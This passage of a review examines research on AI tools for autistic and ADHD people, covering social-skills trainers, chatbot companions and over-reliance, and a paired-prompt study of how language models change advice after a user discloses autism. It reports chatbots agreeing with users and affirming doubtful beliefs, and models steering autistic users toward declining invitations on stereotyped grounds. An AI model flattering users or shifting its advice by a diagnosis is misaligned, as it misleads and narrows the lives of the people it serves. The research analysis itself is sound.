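The result for competitive jobs is the most important in this field so far, because it shows a difference in people's lives and not only in a test. But it is fragile, since two competitive jobs in the smaller group would have made the difference non-significant. The teachers also knew who had done the training and may have encouraged those students to aim higher. The figures for any job don't establish a difference, though Disability Scoop used them to report that trained students were much more likely to find work. In the adult trial, training predicted getting a position once the researchers adjusted for confidence and earlier paid work, but 23 people are too few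 to support much adjustment.

Shenk and colleagues also report a financial interest in the adult trial. The University of Michigan was to receive royalties on the software, and three of the authors were employees and shareholders of SIMmersion, the company that makes it.

For comparison, the same review covers three trials of an adapted version of Project SEARCH, which gives autistic students about nine months of hospital internships with on-site support. In the largest trial, 73% of the interns had a competitive job a year after leaving school, compared with 17% of the control group, but so many of the control group had dropped out of the trial by then that the size of the difference is uncertain. A few hours with a virtual manager are unlikely to help as much as nine months at work, and schools have no reason to treat the software as a replacement.

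### Trials that can rule out more

A larger school trial of the interview training should show whether the job result can be repeated. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Interview TIME* lists 200 planned participants and 15 locations, with usual services as the comparison. Tundra Space's *Interview TIME* gives December 2026 as the planned finish date. The results will be far more precise than the first trial's, but the comparison group will again get no extra activity.

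WorkChat, from the same Michigan group and SIMmersion, is closer to Noora in what it teaches. It covers conversation with customers, coworkers and supervisors. Users first watch short lessons from Sage, a virtual job coach, on skills such as listening and taking criticism. They then practise with a virtual colleague while Sage's gestures and expressions show how the conversation is going, and they get a score out of 100. Finally, they work through a virtual day in which one conversation affects the next.

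*Enhancing pre-employment transition services* (Smith, Sherwood and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned trial of WorkChat with an active control, which Noora's trial lacked. Students at a residential training college in Michigan would get either WorkChat or 18 hours of typing lessons, quizzes and current affairs, so both groups would spend time on a computer with something new. Assessors wouldn't know which group each student was in. About 70% of the college's autistic students were already finding work within three months of graduating, so the trial mainly tests whether WorkChat users are more likely to keep their jobs for nine months. The planned sample was 338 students, but BiotechHunter's *Work Chat* lists 300, with a completion date of February 2026.

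A second WorkChat trial, held online, finished in July 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *An Online Evaluation of Work Chat*. It had 234 participants, nearly eight times as many as Noora's trial. But according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An Online Evaluation of Work Chat*, half of them just got WorkChat later, so the trial has the same limitation as Noora's waitlist. The college trial is the better test of whether the content of the training matters.

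### A chatbot for children with ADHD

Much less of the research on AI for ADHD concerns conversation. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* (Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis, 2026) reviewed 24 randomized trials, including Noora's. ADHD was the most common diagnosis, but many of the programs were games or exercises that adapt to the user's performance. In one trial, adults with ADHD spent three weeks learning about their condition from either a chatbot or a conventional app. Inattention fell in both groups, so the conversational format may not have caused the improvement.

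In *Does artificial intelligence-supported rhythm-enhanced phonological awareness training improve early reading in children*, Zhang, Huang and Li (2026) randomized 165 Chinese kindergarten children with ADHD to three groups. All three had two half-hour sessions a week with a chatbot for eight weeks, so comparing them separates the effect of the lesson content from the novelty of the chatbot. One group practised hearing and separating the sounds in words, another did the same with added rhythm, and the third did storybook activities. The chatbot gave all the instructions and corrections, while an adult handled the device and brought the child's attention back when it wandered.

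Both groups that practised sounds became better at recognizing syllables, rhymes, tones and individual sounds than the storybook group. On a test of 120 Chinese characters, the children whose practice also included rhythm read about seven more than those who practised sounds alone. Every group used the chatbot, so its novelty can't explain these differences, but the trial also can't show whether a teacher would have done better or worse. The trial excluded children with ADHD who were also autistic, and the analysis left out 19 children who withdrew. The results support structured practice with a chatbot and adult help, but they concern early reading, not social skills.

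### Whose rules of conversation?

Stanford's AI institute, which helped fund Noora, announced the trial under the headline *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025). *Noora*, a post on the autistic-written blog Autism Answers Back, objected that this treats empathy as something autistic people lack and everyone else has. Milton's double empathy problem puts the misunderstanding on both sides, but Noora trains only autistic people. The post calls the result mimicry and points out that the trial didn't measure whether participants felt less lonely or whether their conversation partners understood them better.

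The trial's results count against the headline. Participants correctly judged the emotion of a statement 93% of the time, so they could already tell, at least in writing, whether news was good or bad, but they often didn't give the expected reply. Noora's rejection of "Me too" also illustrates the complaint about conformity. Koegel and colleagues say that Noora accepts many kinds of answer, but here it applied a narrower rule than the human raters did.

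The developers' main reply is that users asked for the help. Of the 53 people who came forward, 51 said they wanted to improve their social skills, and many participants asked to keep using Noora afterwards. Fourteen of the 15 who used it would recommend it. These people had answered an advertisement for this kind of study, so their views can't be taken to represent autistic people in general. Still, they can decide what they want for themselves, and an adult who wants to get on better with coworkers should be free to practise even if critics disapprove. The argument is weaker for an eleven-year-old, whose parents may want the training more than the child does, although the researchers did require children's agreement and two adolescents declined.

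*It's the only thing I can trust* (2024), a study of how autistic workers might use language models for help with communication, found a split like the one over Noora, between what the workers wanted and what practitioners thought was good for them.

Much of what the critics propose is compatible with what Noora's users want. Autism Answers Back suggests model answers by autistic authors, a choice of conversational styles, and training for non-autistic people too. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a tool that trains non-autistic people by having them practise with an AI character that speaks directly and literally, as many autistic people do. Its designers argue that constantly adapting to non-autistic norms makes conversation inauthentic and exhausting. Even the WorkChat team say that part of the problem is employers' lack of training in communicating with autistic people, though their program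 trains only autistic employees.

Koegel and colleagues came closest to the blog's questions when they asked participants how confident they felt. In the practice group, the number who were confident or very confident in their overall conversation skills rose from four to seven out of 15, and on the waitlist it rose from four to five. The difference is too small to tell us much. The larger trial could ask both people after each call how well it went and how tiring it was. If Noora's users give more of the expected replies but find conversation more exhausting, they should know that before deciding whether to keep practising.

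## Everyday use of chatbots by autistic people and the risk of over-reliance

Noora's designers ruled out open conversation, but many autistic people already talk to ChatGPT, Replika and similar systems with no set limits on subject or length. They often describe large benefits, many of them practical. Researchers know much less about how often this use turns into over-reliance, or whether this happens more often in autistic people than in others.

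### How many people use chatbots for company or advice

National surveys only roughly indicate how many autistic people or people with ADHD use chatbots for emotional support or companionship, because their headline figures cover all adults. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of US adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and that a third of those considered it a friend. The Elon survey counted more kinds of use, including amusement and role-play, so its higher figure doesn't necessarily contradict Pew's.

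Young adults seem to use AI companions more. For *Me, myself and AI*, Muldoon and Mullally (2025) surveyed about 1,160 people aged 18 to 24 in the UK through an online panel. They found that 79% had tried an AI companion and 41% used one at least a few times a week. Most gave curiosity as a reason, while 17% wanted to practise social skills and 10% wanted friendship. About one in six sometimes felt dependent on a companion and used it more than they would like.

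A general survey of this size provides little information about autistic people, even if it records who is autistic. If 1% to 3% of the age group is autistic, the British sample included about 12 to 35 autistic people. At the average rate, two to six of them would have reported feeling dependent, which is too few for a useful estimate.

The result would also depend on how the survey identified autistic people. Asking for a formal diagnosis leaves out adults who never managed to get an assessment, while accepting self-identification includes some people a clinician wouldn't diagnose. A questionnaire about autistic traits gives everyone a score, but most people who take it aren't autistic. Many surveys of chatbot use don't collect such details. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) acknowledges that a US survey of young people who got mental health advice from chatbots didn't record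 whether the advice was for a diagnosed illness.

### What autistic users say they gain

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest collection of first-hand accounts here. The researchers searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. They used a language model to remove irrelevant posts, such as news stories, which left 3,984 of 6,013. The lead researcher read these, labelled what people said about benefits and risks, and grouped the labels into four uses and three risks.

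Translation between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating accounted for 36% of the 239 labels for benefits. One user wanted to tell a colleague angrily that they had already contacted them three times that week about a problem. ChatGPT turned this into a polite message asking the colleague to take the lead on fixing it. Others paste in messages they have received and ask whether they contain sarcasm or a hidden meaning. KSL's *How AI is transforming the lives of neurodivergent people* reports that Kate D'hotman, a horror film director with autism and ADHD, uploaded months of messages with her best friend after a misunderstanding to see what she might have missed. In The Star's *It's the most empathetic voice in my life* (2025), she says she has never understood how people read social cues.

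Getting tasks started accounted for another 24%. Many autistic people have trouble with executive function, the ability to plan, begin and organize tasks. One person with "task paralysis" typed in everything that needed doing and asked ChatGPT to put it in order. Sarah Rickwood, a project manager with ADHD and autism, told the reporters that ChatGPT had "allowed me to do a lot more with my brain" at work, including writing clearer emails and business cases.

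In 21% of the labels, people used ChatGPT to explore or affirm an autistic identity. Some asked it for questions based on the diagnostic criteria, or for words to describe experiences they had struggled to explain. One said they discovered they were autistic through ChatGPT, and a professional confirmed it a year later. Others felt at home with its literal, orderly style, and one called it "the first place that thinks in a way we do".

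The remaining 19% concerned calming emotions. One user typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and said it helped. Other users said they could ask the same anxious question repeatedly without wearing out a friend. They also didn't have to mask (hide their autistic traits to fit in), because the chatbot wouldn't take offence at a blunt reply.

These benefits differ from those most robot trials measured. The person at the pool wanted to get through the next few minutes, not to learn a skill to use later without the chatbot. Ms Brackley, who has dyslexia, ADHD and autism, defends this kind of use in the BBC's *The chatbot has transformed my life*, asking why someone who has difficulty walking wouldn't use a crutch. By her standard, using ChatGPT for every difficult email for years could be a success.

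Some users report that the benefit carries over to conversations with people. Elías López, the data analyst who rehearsed conversations about his autism on Paradot, told Scientific American that when he tells people he is autistic, they react very differently from how he had feared. People with other conditions give similar accounts. In *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*, Giri, Brady and Marathe (2026) interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults, including people with ADHD, social anxiety and learning disorders, and describe both benefits and tensions in the participants' everyday use of chatbots. They recruited through university mailing lists and neurodivergence forums on Reddit, so the participants were probably more comfortable with technology than most.

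### Three risks in the same posts

The first risk Ma and colleagues list is "reinforcing delusional thinking". ChatGPT tends to agree with its users, so it may treat a paranoid or speculative idea as plausible. This is a serious concern, but the posts they quote are mostly about something milder. In one, a user warns others against using ChatGPT to diagnose autism because it "is coded to agree with you". In another, a user describes persuading ChatGPT to call itself "autism-adjacent". Neither post shows a person becoming deluded, though others in the collection may.

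The same behaviour appears among the benefits. One person used ChatGPT's questionnaire to establish "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic, and this counts as affirming an identity. If ChatGPT simply agreed with what the person already believed, their certainty was unjustified, even if the belief was true. Another user went on to get a professional assessment, which is a good way to find out whether such a belief is true.

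The second risk is that the chatbot's voice replaces the user's own. One person started using ChatGPT for messages because it got good results, and eventually couldn't send an email without it. Each successful email gave them another reason to think their own wording wasn't good enough. They felt that "computer algorithms" were interacting with people through them, and called it "the ultimate masking". This is the paper's clearest description of reliance turning into over-reliance, and it began with the most popular benefit.

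Third, some users felt that using ChatGPT conflicted with their strong sense of justice, which they connected with being autistic. They objected to its environmental harm, its use of other people's work and its effect on creative jobs. One had stopped using it, despite accepting that it could make life easier for autistic people. That person lost useful help, but this isn't over-reliance. If anything, strong ethical objections should protect against over-reliance.

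### What public posts can't show

The labels don't measure how common these benefits and risks are. There were almost five times as many labels for benefits as for risks, but one person can write several posts, and someone who is pleased with a new tool may post more than someone who stops using it. A person whose delusion the chatbot has reinforced is also unlikely to describe it as a delusion.

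The search only found posts that mentioned both autism and ChatGPT. It missed autistic users who wrote about ChatGPT without mentioning autism, so the posts probably exaggerate how closely autistic people connect the two. Many non-autistic people also use ChatGPT to soften angry emails, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether autistic people do this more often or depend on it more.

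The figure of 3,984 is also not a count of autistic users. The language model was supposed to keep only first-person accounts, but the lead researcher still had to exclude posts about someone else, such as an autistic husband. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't verify anyone's diagnosis or rule out posts written by AI. They also expect their sample to favour fluent, technically confident people over non-speaking people and those who need more support.

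They go beyond their evidence when they attribute the danger partly to autistic users' "inability to distinguish between emotional validation and factual confirmation". Nobody tested this ability, and several of the people they quote were warning others about this confusion.

### When reliance becomes over-reliance

Researchers can usually identify over-reliance on AI in decision-making by checking whether people accept its wrong answers. Emotional support has no equivalent of a wrong answer, and hours of use are not a reliable measure of over-reliance either. In the British survey, 17% felt dependent on a companion but only about 8% used one for an hour or more a day, so at least half of those who felt dependent used one for less than an hour a day. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, similarly found that neither time spent nor existing dependence measures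 matched people's own reports of dependence well.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of the risks in relationships with AI companions, defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and help with regulating feelings. It counts this as over-reliance when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. A woman who talks to a companion every evening and enjoys it is reliant, but if she lets it decide whether she should leave her boyfriend, she may be over-reliant.

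To make this observable, the team reviewed research on social and companion AI and kept 44 papers that described specific behaviour. From these they derived 14 behaviours that a reader could identify in a conversation. They then used another 69 papers, on relationships between people as well as with AI, to list 35 possible harms, such as distress, loss of confidence and withdrawal from friends. They kept the two lists separate so they could examine whether the behaviours and harms occurred together.

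They tested the taxonomy on conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier study. Removing those that were purely fictional role-play left 114 conversations from 110 adults. Three to five people labelled each conversation message by message, and they kept a label only if most of them agreed.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations, or 63%. The table shows nine of them.

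| Behaviour | Conversations containing it (of 114) | Times it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 457 |
| Sharing private life | 35 | 608 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 201 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 | 178 |
| Letting it judge emotional matters | 13 | 87 |
| Saying that it alone meets a need | 5 | 16 |
| Not needing to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
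| Feeling less alone | 4 | 7 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 |

The 63% figure would be a badly misleading estimate of over-reliance. The two most common behaviours are ordinary in anyone who likes a companion app, and the compulsive and exclusive behaviour that defines over-reliance was rare. The method probably explains some of that rarity, because a transcript seldom shows what a person has stopped doing elsewhere. A few people also account for much of the total, since five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

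Harm appeared in 12 conversations, about one in ten. One woman had come to depend on a chatbot's advice about her boyfriend, and told it she would hold it responsible if they broke up and things went badly. She also felt sad to be confiding in an AI because she seemed to have nobody else. Another became distressed after her chatbot recommended a therapist, because she couldn't afford one. The advice was reasonable, and the distress seems to have come mainly from her circumstances.

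Over-reliance and harm overlap partly by definition. "Dependency" is one of the listed harms, and it was the one that most often occurred alongside emotional dependence on the AI. We should expect labels with such similar meanings to appear together, so their overlap is little evidence about whether dependence leads to anything worse. The chats were donated by living users, so they were also unlikely to include the most serious outcomes, such as the deaths that have led to lawsuits.

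The team then tried to automate the labelling with three open-weight language models. At least one version met their standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. None did for compulsive return or not needing to talk to other people, which are perhaps the most direct signs of over-reliance. These two behaviours had only six examples in total, so failure was likely.

Even the successful detectors might raise many false alarms in practice, because the behaviour they look for was much more common in the tests than in the original conversations. A fifth of the messages in each test contained it, but users let the AI judge emotional matters, for example, in fewer than 1% of their original messages. If a detector caught 90% of these cases and wrongly flagged 5% of other messages, about 82% of its alerts would be correct in the test, but only about 11% in the original conversations.

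### Would the taxonomy fit autistic users?

Nguyen and colleagues didn't analyse autistic users separately, and some of the behaviours may mean something different for them. For example, the possible warning signs include "feeling less alone", which might be a lonely autistic adult's main reason for using the app. The researchers acknowledge that no single behaviour establishes a problem, and that labelling behaviour this way can impose assumptions about how people ought to seek support, particularly on those with few alternatives.

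Asking a chatbot whether an emotional reaction was justified counts as deferring to it. Many of the autistic people in the posts Ma and colleagues studied do something very similar when they ask what a message means or whether someone is manipulating them. They regard this as translation, which makes sense if non-autistic conversation is partly foreign to them. But the chatbot knows only one side of the dispute and tends to support the person telling it. Someone who checks one confusing message is much safer than someone who no longer trusts their own judgment of a friend. Telling the chatbot about being autistic may not solve this. PsyPost's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious stereotypical advice* reports that its advice can then become more cautious and stereotyped.

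The taxonomy could also miss the user who couldn't send an email without ChatGPT but may have felt no affection for it. A good measure for autistic users would need to cover practical dependence too, while allowing for aids that a disabled person expects to keep using. One test would be whether people who could write an ordinary message before using the chatbot can still do so when it is down.

### Autistic traits and attachment to chatbots

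Two surveys directly examine whether people with more autistic traits become more attached to chatbots. In *Theory of Mind and Social Anxiety in Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots*, Suriano, Fabio and Plebe surveyed 286 Italians aged 18 to 35 who used ChatGPT at least once a week. Participants completed the Autism Spectrum Quotient, a 50-item questionnaire about traits such as attention to detail and enjoyment of social occasions, and the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which the Qrobot trial also used.

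People with more autistic traits were slightly more attached to ChatGPT. The correlation was $r = 0.176$, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.29. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other:

$$r^2 = 0.176^2 \approx 0.03$$

Autistic traits therefore accounted for about 3% of the variation in attachment, so even a wide difference in autistic traits between two users is almost no help in guessing which of them is more attached.

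Social anxiety rose strongly with autistic traits ($r = 0.527$) but had almost no relationship with attachment to chatbots ($r = 0.027$, not significant). This is surprising if anxious people become attached to chatbots because they fear other people. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may feel safe to an anxious person without being emotionally rewarding. People who did worse on the eyes test were a little more attached ($r = -0.195$), and in the researchers' model this accounted for nearly a third of the link between autistic traits and attachment. That part of the result is uncertain because it narrowly misses their strict significance threshold of 0.003.

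Most of these participants were not autistic. The average score was about 21 out of 50, below a common clinical cutoff of 29, and probably only 25 to 30 people scored above it. The link could be stronger or weaker in people with an autism diagnosis.

Attachment was also generally low. The researchers measured it by adapting a questionnaire about attachment to brands, with statements such as "I feel affection for ChatGPT". The average total score was 21.73 over 12 statements, which means that most people disagreed with most of them. The lowest reported score was 9, but anyone who answered all 12 statements on the stated scale of 1 to 7 would score at least 12, so there may be a mistake in the scoring or the reporting. Affection for ChatGPT also isn't the same as over-reliance, and the survey didn't measure whether anyone had trouble stopping.

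In the second survey, of 327 people aged 18 to 35, Suriano et al. added loneliness and anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things. Autistic traits again had a modest direct link with attachment. Anthropomorphism and difficulty reading other people's minds helped explain the link, but loneliness and social anxiety didn't. Social anxiety didn't help explain it in the first survey either, though both surveys come from the same team and neither can show causation.

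The evidence on ADHD is less direct. People with more ADHD symptoms tend to report more problematic phone use, so a similar link with chatbot use is plausible. But phones interrupt people with notifications and offer endless things to scroll through, whereas a chatbot mostly responds only when the user writes. Someone with ADHD might use one for hours or lose interest within a week. A study would need to measure dependence on chatbots directly, preferably in people diagnosed with ADHD.

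### Reasons autistic users might be more or less exposed

Several features of autism could make over-reliance more likely, but researchers have tested only some of them. The table compares the two Suriano surveys with research on general users, mostly from *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of studies on problematic AI use.

| Possible reason | Surveys of autistic traits | Research on general users |
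|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Didn't explain attachment | Consistently goes with emotional dependence |
| Social anxiety | Didn't explain attachment in either survey | Goes with problematic use |
| Seeing the AI as human | Helped explain attachment | Goes with problematic use |
| Constant availability | Not measured | Findings inconsistent |
| Literal trust in answers | Not measured | Seeing the AI as trustworthy goes with problematic use |
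| Intense or repetitive interests | Not measured | – |

Loneliness seems an obvious reason, since autistic adults are lonelier than others on average. The results in the table look contradictory, but loneliness may make people use a chatbot compulsively without making them fonder of it. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that surveys taken at a single time can't show whether distress came before or after heavy AI use. For the general population, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on AI companions as mixed.

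Constant availability is probably both a benefit and a risk. A chatbot can answer every message from an overwhelmed person at a swimming pool, which no friend could do, but someone who can always get reassurance in seconds may never find out that the anxiety would have passed anyway. Autistic users also value being able to talk at length about an intense interest without boring anyone. Ma and colleagues count this as a benefit, but they also found people using ChatGPT to research medical symptoms obsessively. Discussing railway timetables endlessly is harmless enough, but discussing a feared illness that way could do real damage.

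It is harder to judge whether autistic users are more likely than others to trust a chatbot's flattery. Valentina Pitardi, who studies the emotional effects of companion apps, told Scientific American that users can end up with "an algorithm dressed up as a human telling you that you're right". People who take statements literally might be more likely to believe such reassurance, but they may also be good at noticing when an answer contradicts the previous one. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving autistic and non-autistic users the same flattering but false answers and comparing how many they accept.

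Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots May Hinder Social Skills in Neurodiverse Individuals* reports a more general warning from Andrew Franze and colleagues in Australia. They worry that people with social difficulties will become dependent on chatbots and withdraw further, because a chatbot offers no resistance and users can pause or end the conversation whenever they like. Their letter argues this without new data. They also treat control over the conversation purely as a drawback, though some autistic people can only take part in a conversation if they have that control. López prefers messaging because he can't tolerate the noise of a phone call. If typing to people is an acceptable adjustment, pausing a conversation isn't in itself a bad habit.

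### Companions and loneliness

The review *Can Chatbot Companions Alleviate Loneliness in Autistic Users?*, by Hollis et al., argues that autistic adults are often lonely because social settings don't accommodate them, not because they lack interest in people. A companion app may make a lonely evening better, but it doesn't make social settings quieter or their unwritten rules clearer. The review compares chatbot companions with the methods researchers usually propose for reducing loneliness and concludes that companions may serve as temporary support. It also warns that they could increase isolation or dependence unless designers stop assuming that everyone communicates and forms relationships in the same way.

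*Empathic AI for Autism* gives a technical reason for this concern. Emotion-recognition software is trained mostly on how non-autistic people express emotion, so it may misread an autistic user. A companion chatbot that mistakes a flat tone for indifference would repeat a misunderstanding the user already has with people.

Both papers mainly offer arguments about what companions could do, and it would take a trial to show whether autistic users become less lonely. Catherine Lord thinks AI for autistic users should have to pass rigorous trials, as new drugs do. This is reasonable for an app sold as a treatment for loneliness, but it would be harder to apply to ChatGPT, which autistic people were using for company before anyone thought of testing it for that purpose.

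*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) reports on several months of correspondence with Andrea, a middle-aged autistic businesswoman whom Hollis found through a Replika forum. Andrea's six-month relationship with a Replika companion called Xander ended when a software update corrupted him. One case from a forum for enthusiasts doesn't show how most autistic users fare, but it does show that a user can lose a companion while the company is still in business and the app still opens. Such a loss is harder to prepare for than an announced shutdown like Moxie's.

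## How chatbot advice changes when a user discloses autism

Autistic people often ask chatbots for advice about other people, and some mention that they are autistic, hoping for advice that suits them better. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this disclosure by giving six language models the same dilemmas with and without a statement that the user was autistic. When the user disclosed autism, the models much more often advised turning down invitations and sticking with the familiar.

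### How the paired-prompt method works

In a paired-prompt test, researchers ask a chatbot the same question many times with the disclosure of autism and many times without it, then compare how often each recommendation appears. A single answer can't show the effect of disclosure, because the chatbot might have given the same advice without it, or different advice if asked again. Only the disclosure differs between the two sets of prompts, so any difference in advice too large to be due to chance comes from the disclosure.

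The researchers took 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier studies, such as that they are introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options for each. In the introversion dilemma, a tired worker must choose between joining colleagues for drinks and going home to rest. Each of the six models then generated 20 variations of each dilemma, for a total of 120 per stereotype.

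Every model answered every dilemma ten times without the disclosure and ten times with it, using five wordings of "I am autistic". The models had to pick option A or B before giving a reason, so that their choices could be counted by letter. The researchers also ran each dilemma with users who claimed the stereotyped trait, such as being introverted, and with users who claimed the opposite, such as being outgoing. This produced about 345,000 answers in total.

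Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answered the invitation dilemmas 1,200 times in each version. It advised declining 186 times when the user didn't mention autism and 892 times when the user did:

$$\frac{892}{1200} - \frac{186}{1200} = 74.3\% - 15.5\% = 58.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

Wohn and colleagues report this as a gap of 0.79, which is the difference between the two rates divided by the larger one. This figure depends on which option is counted: counting advice to join the colleagues gives 0.70 from the same answers, although the difference in percentage points is the same.

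A change of 59 points is far too large to be chance. Some of the smaller differences are less certain than they look, because the significance tests treat all 1,200 answers as independent, when they came from asking 120 dilemmas ten times each.

### Which advice changed most

The table shows how often each model gave the more cautious advice, first without the disclosure and then with it.

| Model | Decline the invitation | Choose a familiar favourite | Don't pursue romance |
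|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% → 74% | 62% → 93% | 39% → 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% → 61% | 20% → 73% | 24% → 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 74% | 64% → 95% | 29% → 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% → 77% | 59% → 94% | 29% → 46% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% → 84% | 24% → 79% | 49% → 69% |
| Qwen3 235B | 44% → 75% | 23% → 60% | 33% → 40% |

When a user disclosed autism, advice to decline invitations and advice to choose a favourite, such as a film the user had already seen ten times, each rose by about 40 points on average. Advice against romance rose by about 12 points, though Gemini's small increase wasn't statistically significant.

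Claude's advice on invitations changed the most when users disclosed autism, because it encouraged nearly everyone else to go out. Its advice to autistic users was no more cautious than Gemini's or Qwen's. Llama was the most likely to tell autistic users to stay at home.

The models advised autistic users to be cautious in some situations but not others. GPT-4o mini was more likely to advise autistic users to demand that someone stop an annoying habit (80% against 71% for other users) and to push for an unusual idea in a group project (82% against 70%). Disclosure made little difference to advice about being honest with a friend, correcting a colleague's mistake or attempting a difficult problem. It changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

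### Naming a trait instead of the diagnosis

Saying "I am autistic" changed advice about invitations more than saying "I am introverted" in five of the six models, which suggests that a stereotype of autistic people as introverted does not fully explain those models' advice. The two statements had the same effect in Gemini. GPT-4o mini advised declining 37% of the time when the user disclosed nothing, 54% when the user claimed to be introverted, shy or similar, and 77% when the user disclosed autism. All six models also recommended a familiar favourite more often to users who disclosed autism than to users who called themselves obsessive or inflexible.

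For romance, however, the trait words had more effect than autism in every model except Llama. But those words included "ugly" and "loner" as well as "asexual", so they are a poor test of whether a model associates autism with not wanting relationships.

Stereotypes explain only part of the change. The dilemmas in which a stereotyped trait most affected the advice were often not those in which autism did, and the average correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.01 to 0.33 depending on the model. The stereotype of autistic people as dangerous fits especially badly. Llama and DeepSeek advised users who called themselves violent or intimidating to confront someone more often than they advised calm users to, but they gave this advice to autistic users less often than to users who disclosed nothing. Treating autistic users as dangerous should have had the opposite effect. A general assumption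 that autistic people need protection from stress seems a more likely explanation.

The researchers didn't test whether disclosing an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed, also changes the advice. Some of the effect may therefore arise because a model treats anything a user mentions as relevant to the decision. That tendency can't explain the whole effect on invitations, because users who called themselves outgoing were told to decline less often than those who disclosed nothing.

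### What autistic people thought of the advice

Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. The interviewer was autistic too and told them so. Each participant saw three charts showing how disclosing autism had changed the models' recommendations, and three pairs of full replies, with one reply in each pair written after disclosure and the other without it.

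Participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One welcomed it because they didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." One participant was furious at a reply that discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, because they felt such advice could do real damage, while another thought it made some sense in that situation. Some participants' views also varied from one example to the next.

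Several participants liked the more specific, step-by-step style of the replies to autistic users. Others found it condescending or thought the tone was colder. The paper's title comes from a participant who felt that one reply treated the user like Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*.

The models' explanations made some participants view the advice more favourably. One had assumed the reasoning behind a recommendation was condescending, then read an explanation that cited concern for the user's comfort. But the models had to give their decision before the reason, so the explanation may have been a justification for a choice already made. A considerate explanation is therefore weak evidence that the choice wasn't based on a stereotype.

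Most participants would still tell a chatbot they were autistic when asking for this kind of advice, including some who had strongly criticized the examples. Only one said they wouldn't. Another planned to tell ChatGPT as soon as the interview ended. Several preferred to describe relevant traits or needs instead of giving the diagnosis, and one wanted somewhere to enter their traits and what they were working on. The researchers had chosen the examples, and two of the 11 participants never used chatbots, so the interviews show a range of opinion but not how common each view is.

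### When a change in advice is a mistake

A user who mentions being autistic presumably expects the disclosure to affect the advice. Advice to go home may suit someone close to burnout but not someone who has been lonely for months. The researchers deliberately wrote dilemmas in which both options were reasonable.

The advice to users who hadn't mentioned autism isn't a neutral standard. Claude told them to accept the invitation 84% of the time, even though the dilemmas were about people who were tired. Perhaps it recommended going out too often, and its advice to autistic users was closer to what most people would want.

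Researchers can't call the change a mistake without knowing what the users wanted or what happened to them afterwards. They could add a goal to each dilemma, such as wanting to make friends at work. If a model still told autistic users to stay at home more often than it told other users with the same goal and tiredness, it would be giving the diagnosis more weight than what the user had said. Researchers could also ask a large number of autistic and non-autistic people to judge the same replies. Wohn and colleagues say that no dataset of such judgments exists. The best evidence would come from following people who took the advice to see whether they became less exhausted or more isolated.

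Advice that matches what autistic people prefer on average could still be bad for many individuals. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot could ask what the user hopes to get out of the evening or suggest going for half an hour. The forced choice between two options ruled out both replies, and participants found it unrealistic. The results show which way the models lean, but may exaggerate how often a chatbot would tell a real user to stay at home.

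A tendency toward cautious advice could matter more when the advice is repeated. Telling someone to skip one evening out is harmless, but a person who asks about every invitation for a year might see much less of their colleagues. They would also have more evenings free to talk to the chatbot, which is one way cautious advice could lead users to replace human company with a chatbot. Nobody has tested whether users follow the advice closely enough for this to happen.

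Mistakes are easier to identify when advice conflicts with something the user has already said. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled Americans about what they tell chatbots. One, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, had told an assistant about the condition. When they later said they felt unwell, the assistant failed to adjust its advice and suggested getting up and taking a walk.

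### Whether newer models do the same

The six models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on later ones. The closest test is *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026), which used GPT-5's chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gupta and Buryi asked each of 24 questions with no user profile, with a profile alone, and with a profile plus instructions on how to adapt, including not to advise masking. The four profiles covered autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD.

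Two language models scored how far each reply encouraged masking, from 0 to 4. With the profile alone, the average score barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.58 for Claude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for GPT. With the explicit instructions, the averages fell to 0.31 and 0.50. This suggests that a model told that a user is autistic may still advise them to act like everyone else unless it is also told not to.

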